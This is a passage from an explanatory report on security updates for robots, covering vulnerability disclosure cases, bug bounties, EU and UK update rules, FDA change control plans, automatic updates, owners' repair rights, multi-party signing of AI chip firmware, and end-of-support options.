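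Cloud repairs are easier to check than firmware repairs. Laflamme could resend the request that had worked in May and see whether the server now rejected it. That one test covers every robot that depends on the server, whereas a firmware test requires having the robot and covers only one version on one model. But an outsider can't see what changed on the server, and the maker could later undo the repair without anyone noticing.

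### Publication, shared secrets and bounties

Publication seems to have made some makers fix flaws faster. SharkNinja had 134 days to fix the flaw in its vacuums before tokay0 published it, and fixed it seven days afterwards. The company may have been about to finish anyway, but the Go1 repair followed the same pattern. But publication also meant that for a week anyone could read how to attack the vacuums while the attack still worked.

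Publishing a flaw to put pressure on the maker is a worse trade-off when the flaw is in firmware. After the Bluetooth flaw became public, Unitree promised fixes within nine days, but a year later no outsider had confirmed one. Researchers who publish for this reason should therefore consider how quickly the maker can deliver a repair. They should also consider what staying silent would achieve if the maker has stopped answering, as Unitree had.

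Unitree treated Laflamme much better than it had treated Makris and Finisterre. It replied promptly, reproduced his attacks and paid him, and he described the collaboration on the G1 as close to ideal, according to Paganini. The company may have learned from the criticism in 2025. It was also preparing to go public, and a missing server check is much easier to fix than a Bluetooth login built into four models. Two cases are too few to show which of these explains the difference.

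Because of the earlier dispute, Makris and AHA! published the hard-coded key flaw in Unitree's update packages (CVE-2026-1442) without warning the company first, even though its new disclosure programme had been open for months.

Unitree's robots shared a Bluetooth key and Yarbo's shared a password, so a flaw in one robot exposed the whole fleet. Replacing a shared secret requires updating every robot, while a maker can cancel a key on its own server in minutes. Shark's vacuums had separate certificates but were still exposed, so a maker needs both individual credentials and a server that limits what each credential can do.

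Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, are a modest incentive. Laflamme received $6,700 in total from Unitree, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.. If his three months on the G1 were full-time, about 65 working days, that comes to

$6,700 ÷ 65 ≈ $103 a day

This is less than the price of the robot, which costs at least $13,500. DJI paid a researcher $30,000 but did not say for which discovery. At Unitree's rate, research depends largely on people who do it for interest or reputation, or whose employers sell security services. A bounty can still help by giving researchers a contact who is expected to answer, which Makris and Finisterre lacked in May 2025.

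### Why the cases do not give a rate

It would be tempting to count the eight cases and conclude that most makers respond slowly or incompletely. But a slow or hostile response is also what makes a case newsworthy. Suppose researchers report 100 robot flaws, and makers repair 80 promptly and 20 slowly. If 5% of the prompt repairs and half of the slow ones become public stories, readers see

prompt: 80 × 0.05 = 4

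slow: 20 × 0.5 = 10

Slow repairs then make up 71% of the stories but only 20% of the reports. The error could also be in the opposite direction, because a flaw never becomes a story if its maker persuades the researcher to keep it secret.

The choice of robots also biases the sample. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable, so the four published Unitree cases don't show that its robots are less secure than expensive ones that independent researchers can't buy. Makris was involved in three of the eight cases and Laflamme in two others, so their choice of targets and their relations with the makers shape much of the record. The Robotic Hacking Community's database covers far more flaws, with confirmed fixes for about half of its 255 robot-specific records, but it also contains only flaws that somebody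 found and made public.

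## Who must supply updates, and who may control them

Some robot makers ignored flaw reports in 2025 and 2026. Ignoring a report has seldom broken a law, but that is changing, mainly in Europe. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires makers of connected products to supply security updates for a *support period* and to state its end date when they sell the product. Three other sets of rules also deal with updates.

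| Rules | Robots covered | Main duty concerning updates | Applies from | Machines sold earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Most robots with a data connection, but not cars, medical devices or products made only for defence | Free security updates throughout the support period | September 11, 2026 for reporting attacks; December 11, 2027 for the main duties | Reporting only, unless someone substantially modifies the machine |
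| Machinery Regulation (EU) | Factory and other working robots, but not cars or most household appliances | Protecting safety software from tampering and recording its versions | January 20, 2027 | Not covered, unless substantially modified |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Road vehicles with updatable software, including self-driving ones | A controlled, recorded update process | In the EU, July 2022 for new vehicle types and July 2024 for all new vehicles | Only vehicles approved under it |
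| UK product security rules | Consumer robots such as vacuums and lawnmowers | Publishing the date until which security updates will come | April 29, 2024 | Not covered |

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The support period should match how long people can expect to use the product. It must last at least five years, unless the product will be in use for less. The Act mentions industrial control systems as products that often stay in use much longer, so the maker of a robot arm that normally works for 12 years can't simply choose five. But the maker may consider how long its suppliers support the main components, which gives it some grounds to argue for a shorter period.

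Makers have to fix flaws "without delay", but the Act sets no number of days. Each security update has to stay available for ten years after its release or until the support period ends, whichever is later. Where technically feasible, makers must also offer security updates separately from new functions. This rule discourages releases like Universal Robots' 5.25.1, which combined security fixes with new force control. The rule will be hard to apply to retrained AI models but easier for filters, which a maker can update separately.

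The Act lets a maker support only the newest version of its software if customers get that version free and pay nothing extra to adapt their equipment. A factory that would have to reprogram its controllers, as after Universal Robots' PROFIsafe change, could argue that it does have to pay extra.

Online services count as part of a product if the maker designed them and the product needs them to perform one of its functions. A robot vacuum's cloud service would normally be covered. A chatbot that people use only through a website generally falls under other rules. Open-source software that its developer doesn't monetise is also outside the Act, so the developer of a free model probably doesn't have to supply updates to people who download it.

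The reporting duty came first. If a maker learns at nine on Monday morning that attackers are taking over its lawnmowers, it must send the authorities an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, so a maker that never produces a fix never reaches that deadline.

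Makers don't have to report a flaw that a researcher finds in good faith and no attacker has used, so most of the Unitree discoveries would not have triggered a report. Makers do have to report it if an attacker gets malicious code into the update channel. They must also tell affected users about attacks and how users can respond. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes this as a risk-based duty that does not require a public announcement.

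Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) confirms that the reporting duty also covers products already on the market. Someone who bought a Unitree G1 humanoid in 2025 should therefore hear from Unitree if criminals exploit a vulnerability in it, but the Act gives them no right to a patch. If Unitree sold an identical robot in January 2028, it would have to provide both the warning and the patch.

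The reporting channel may still change. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a proposal called the Digital Omnibus would let companies file reports under several EU laws through a single entry point.

### Machines, vehicles and consumer robots

The Machinery Regulation treats tampering as a safety problem. Makers must protect the software that safety depends on from accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running, and it must keep a record of new versions for five years after installation. The regulation doesn't require makers to supply updates for any set period. A connected factory robot will usually have to meet both EU laws, and its maker can use some of the same work to show compliance with both.

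Under this regulation, an owner such as a factory also takes on the maker's legal duties for a robot it modifies, if the maker didn't plan the change and it creates a danger that needs new protective measures. Custom firmware that raises an arm's speed limit could have this effect. An update the maker planned would not count as such a modification, though the [factory may still need to reassess safety](#) before using it.

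UN Regulation No. 156 governs how vehicle makers deliver updates but sets no minimum support period. A maker must show that it can identify the software in each vehicle, check whether an update affects the vehicle's approval, and protect the update from tampering. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software version or enter a safe state. The regulation applies to a self-driving taxi approved as a car, but not to a warehouse robot.

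The UK rule also sets no minimum support period. A lawnmower maker could offer one year of security updates, as long as it published the end date and did not shorten the period afterwards. Buyers can at least compare products before they pay. Under the EU's Act, the same mower would need at least five years of support if people could expect to use it that long.

### Approving a model change in advance

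The maker of an AI model may want to improve it every few months, which is a problem if a regulator has approved only a particular version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets makers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one.

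Suppose a hospital uses software that detects wrist fractures in X-rays of adults. The software's update plan might allow retraining on images from two additional scanner models if the new version detects at least 92% of fractures and correctly identifies at least 90% of healthy wrists in a fixed test set.

| Proposed version | Fractures found | Healthy wrists cleared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
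| Retrained for the new scanners | 93% | 91% | Inside the plan, so the maker can release it |
| Retrained again on more images | 95% | 88% | The change is in the plan, but this version fails its test |
| Extended to children's X-rays | 94% | 92% | Outside the plan, so the maker must go back to the FDA |

The third version scores well, but the plan doesn't cover children, whose growing bones look different on an X-ray. The maker also can't change the pass marks after seeing the second version's results.

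A plan of this kind allows the maker to issue updates but doesn't require it to. It covers only medical devices, but a robot maker and its safety assessor could agree on something similar. The assessor might approve new gripping models in advance for parcels up to 5 kilograms, as long as an independent chip still limits the force. A model for carrying glass would need a new assessment. If the tests in such a plan didn't include a wrapped vase, a new model that breaks one could still pass.

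### Should makers install updates without asking?

A common argument for compulsory automatic updates rests on four premises:

1. Somebody will find flaws in almost any connected robot.
2. Many owners will not install the fixes in time.
3. The maker can deliver fixes that are safe to install.
4. A hijacked robot can harm people other than its owner.

If all four premises are true, the maker should install security fixes without waiting for the owner's consent. The fourth premise justifies overriding the owner, who might be free to accept the risk if that premise were false.

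The evidence for undiscovered flaws is strong, and nobody needs to show that every robot has one. The behaviour of owners is much less certain, since no published study has measured how quickly robot fleets install fixes. If a fifth of a fleet never updates, as in the earlier model of 10,000 robots, automatic installation could help a great deal. Suppose it shortened the half-life of installation from 60 days to two and left only 2% of robots without the fix. Over five years, the exposure would be

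robots that update: 9,800 × (30 + 2/0.693) ≈ 0.32 million

robots that never update: 200 × 1,825 ≈ 0.37 million

total: about 0.69 million robot-days, compared with 4.6 million before

This assumes the maker produces a working fix within 30 days. Compulsory installation cannot remove a flaw that the maker refuses to fix.

The third premise is the weakest. CrowdStrike's customers couldn't hold back its faulty file, and a faulty compulsory update could stop a robot fleet just as quickly. Even a staged rollout can miss a fault. Owners who promptly installed Yarbo's updates could have become less secure.

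If a thief steals a maker's signing key and signs malicious firmware, the owner of a robot that must install every signed update cannot refuse it. The owner couldn't recognise the malicious file by looking at it, but waiting a week to install updates would help if the maker discovered the theft in that time. The same wait would also delay a genuine emergency patch. A maker can ease this conflict by requiring more signatures for an update that skips the waiting period.

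Compulsory updates also let the maker push through changes that have little to do with security. It could remove a function, add a subscription or block another company's gripper, and call the package a security update. Releasing security updates separately from other changes would make this harder. If the maker closes, nobody is left to prepare fixes, but the robots may keep accepting files from anyone who obtains its signing keys.

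The European Union chose a compromise. The Act requires makers to turn on automatic updates by default where they are appropriate, and to let owners postpone them or easily opt out. It doesn't expect automatic updates in industrial settings where they could interfere with operations, but makers must still tell owners about flaws and supply the patches. This seems about right for current robots, because a home vacuum can install a patch while charging overnight, but a factory arm needs a planned stop. But an owner who postpones a serious fix for months should probably have to keep the robot off shared networks until the fix is installed.

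### The owner's right to choose, repair and modify

An owner may want every security patch but not every function. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* defines customization rights as the ability to update only the modules a user needs, through an authorised process that preserves the integrity of the whole system. For example, a camera owner might want motion detection without cloud-based recognition.

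Current products tend to offer users either a choice of software or update protection. According to *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights*, the open-source router system OpenWrt lets users pick individual packages but has no automatic updates or rollback protection. Cisco and TP-Link offer automatic updates and rollback protection but no package manager.

The paper proposes a system called IMUP to combine the two. Each module has a *chameleon hash*, a fingerprint that the holder of a secret key can reproduce with a different file. The server can therefore swap modules, and the device can still check that the combination is valid. The server also solves a computing puzzle for each package, which is meant to make forgery require a lot of computation. For 30,000 customised requests, IMUP cut the server's preparation time by a factor of 2.9 and the devices' downtime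 by a factor of 5.9, compared with an ordinary package manager.

Even with 95% of the secret keys exposed, forging a valid image would take 300 times as much computing as the legitimate server uses. If the server spends one cent on a package, a forger would have to spend three dollars. A maker would need a much harder puzzle to deter anyone who wants to take over a fleet.

IMUP lets owners choose among modules that the system authorises, but they can't install a repair the maker has refused to make. Supporters of a *right to repair* want owners and independent workshops to have the parts, information and access they need to keep a machine working. For his thesis, Mayoral-Vilches took apart three collaborative robots and reported signs of *planned obsolescence*, meaning design choices that shorten a product's useful life. His company would benefit from better access to such robots, but so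 would factories that need to repair them.

Signed firmware can get in the way of repairs. If an arm accepts only joints that the maker's software recognises, a workshop may be unable to use a working spare part. Removing the signature check would solve that problem, but it would also let any attacker who can reach the update agent install their own software. The maker could instead let the owner add a second public key, confirmed with a physical switch inside the locked control box. The robot would then accept software from the maker or from the owner's chosen workshop. The chip that limits force and speed could still accept only the maker's firmware, so a mistake in the owner's software would not remove those limits.

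The wording of the Cyber Resilience Act leaves room for designs that let owners authorise software changes. It requires products to protect programs and settings from changes "not authorised by the user", rather than from changes the maker hasn't authorised. That phrase alone probably doesn't give owners a right to install their own firmware, since the maker must also keep the product secure.

### Several parties signing updates to AI hardware

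In some cases neither the maker nor the owner should be able to change the software alone. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, propose adding security hardware to *AI accelerators*, the chips that train and run large models. A small processor, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the chip, would check how the accelerator is being used. An AI developer could then prove, without revealing the model, that it had kept a training run below an agreed size, for example.

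The proof would be worthless if the developer could replace the checking software, and if one government could replace it, others would fear a hidden means of surveillance. The hardware would therefore accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it. This is the [threshold rule](#) used for signing keys, applied to parties who may distrust each other. Different types of update could need different approvals. An update could also change the rules for approving later ones, but that needs the strictest rule because a temporary majority could use it to shut the others out permanently.

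The main cost in an emergency is time. Suppose there are five parties, and each has an 80% chance of reviewing and approving an urgent patch within a day, independently of the others. If all five must approve, the chance of having the patch approved that day is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%

If any three are enough, it is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94, or 94%

In a political dispute, the parties who approve updates would be unlikely to decide independently, and three allies could refuse together. Requiring fewer approvals gets patches out faster but makes it easier for a few parties to approve a harmful change.

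Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a "rough guess", that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2% in typical conditions, 5% if regulations required the system, and 20% with high-level political support. Nobody has measured what the hardware would cost. The report estimates that building it into the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Firmware changes could arrive sooner, but an attacker with physical access can sometimes make a chip skip a signature check by disrupting its voltage at the right moment.

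The proposal is for data centres. Requiring several outside parties to sign updates would be excessive for most robots, but it might suit a hospital or power-plant fleet where the maker, the operator and a safety body all have good reason to inspect a change.

### Does a certificate still mean anything after AI?

In *Certifying Ghosts*, a July 2026 paper, Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI agents undermine the Cyber Resilience Act before its main duties apply. According to the paper, the Act rests on four unstated assumptions: that finding flaws takes scarce human skill, that a maker can know a product's exploitable flaws at the time of sale, that real attacks are rare enough to notice, and that fixes arrive before attackers are ready.

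He thinks the Act can cope with flaws becoming cheaper to find, because makers can decide which of them to fix first. He considers the other assumptions broken. A robot might pass its assessment, and a week later an AI agent might find a new flaw in it for around $100. The robot has not changed, so nothing triggers a new assessment. He proposes that AI defenders test products continuously, that regulators keep an up-to-date description of what attackers can do, and that a major improvement in attack tools trigger a reassessment.

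To support the proposal, he reports tests on two robots. An AI agent attacked each robot first without protection and then with the Robot Immune System, a security product from Alias Robotics, protecting it. The table gives the share of its objectives that the agent achieved.

| Robot | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 79% | 14% |
| Hookii lawnmower | 75% | 8% |

The attacker never gained full control of the protected robots or control of their safety-critical functions, and the defender flagged the intrusions within 8 and 12 seconds. The paper calls these timings illustrative.

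Mayoral-Vilches, the paper's only author, is evaluating his own company's product and recommending that regulators move towards products like it. The description of the tests omits the number of runs and objectives, and the percentages would fit as few as 14 objectives for the humanoid and 12 for the mower. The protection combined the AI defender with a firewall and other conventional measures. Without a test of the firewall alone, nobody can tell how much the AI contributed. The paper also attributes 38 flaws to the mower, but the earlier study found nine in the mower and a total of 38 across three robots.

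A more basic problem is that both robots tested had known flaws, such as the G1's shared key, that should make them fail the Act's requirements. The tests therefore show that added protection can help a badly secured robot, but not what happens when a robot that meets the requirements faces better attackers.

The Act's duties also continue after sale, despite the phrase "point-in-time". During the support period, the maker has to update its risk assessment, test the product's security regularly and fix flaws without delay. If it has reason to believe the product no longer complies, it has to correct, withdraw or recall it. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges these duties but argues that scheduled patches will come too late. His concern is reasonable, particularly for robots that need a technician for every update. He also proposes reassessing products when attack tools improve, which would address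 a gap, because the Act leaves the maker to judge how much its risks have changed. Regulators could adopt this proposal without requiring an AI defender on every robot. Such a defender would be another program with access to the controls, and it would need secure updates too.

### When support ends

Some makers close before their support periods end. Under the European Union's Act, a maker that is closing must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. It should also consider giving the source code to another company or to the public when support ends, but the Act doesn't require this.

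Isolation is the quickest option, and owners also use it while they wait for a patch. It can work for years with a factory arm that repeats the same task, but it works badly for a robot that needs the maker's cloud to understand speech or store its map.

Another company could continue the updates, but receiving the source code isn't enough. The old robots will reject its patches unless they trust its signing key. The safest time to arrange this is before the original maker closes:

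1. The maker chooses a successor and gives it the source code, the build tools and the test procedures.
2. The successor creates its own signing key and keeps the secret half.
3. The maker sends out a last update, signed with the old key, that adds the successor's public key.
4. Once the robots have installed it, a further update from the successor removes the old key.

If another company takes over a maker's updates, giving it the old secret key would be simpler than getting robots to trust a new one, but riskier, because former employees might have kept copies. A small maker could deposit its code with a third party that releases it if the company fails, and name the successor's key in advance. A robot that was in storage during the last update would still need a technician to make it accept the successor's updates.

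If no successor exists, the maker's final update could let owners install their own keys. The Go2 does not enforce a boot check, so an owner could already replace its software over a cable. This weakness helps attackers, but it could also keep the robot in use after Unitree stops supporting it. However, few warehouses could maintain such software themselves, and public source code also helps attackers look for flaws.

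Retiring a robot makes sense when it has a serious flaw that the owner can neither patch nor keep attackers from reaching. Before selling or scrapping it, the owner should erase its maps, recordings and passwords and cancel its cloud account. The Act requires products under its main rules to have a secure way to delete this data permanently. Selling the robot with the flaw unpatched passes the danger to the next owner, who may not know that support has ended.
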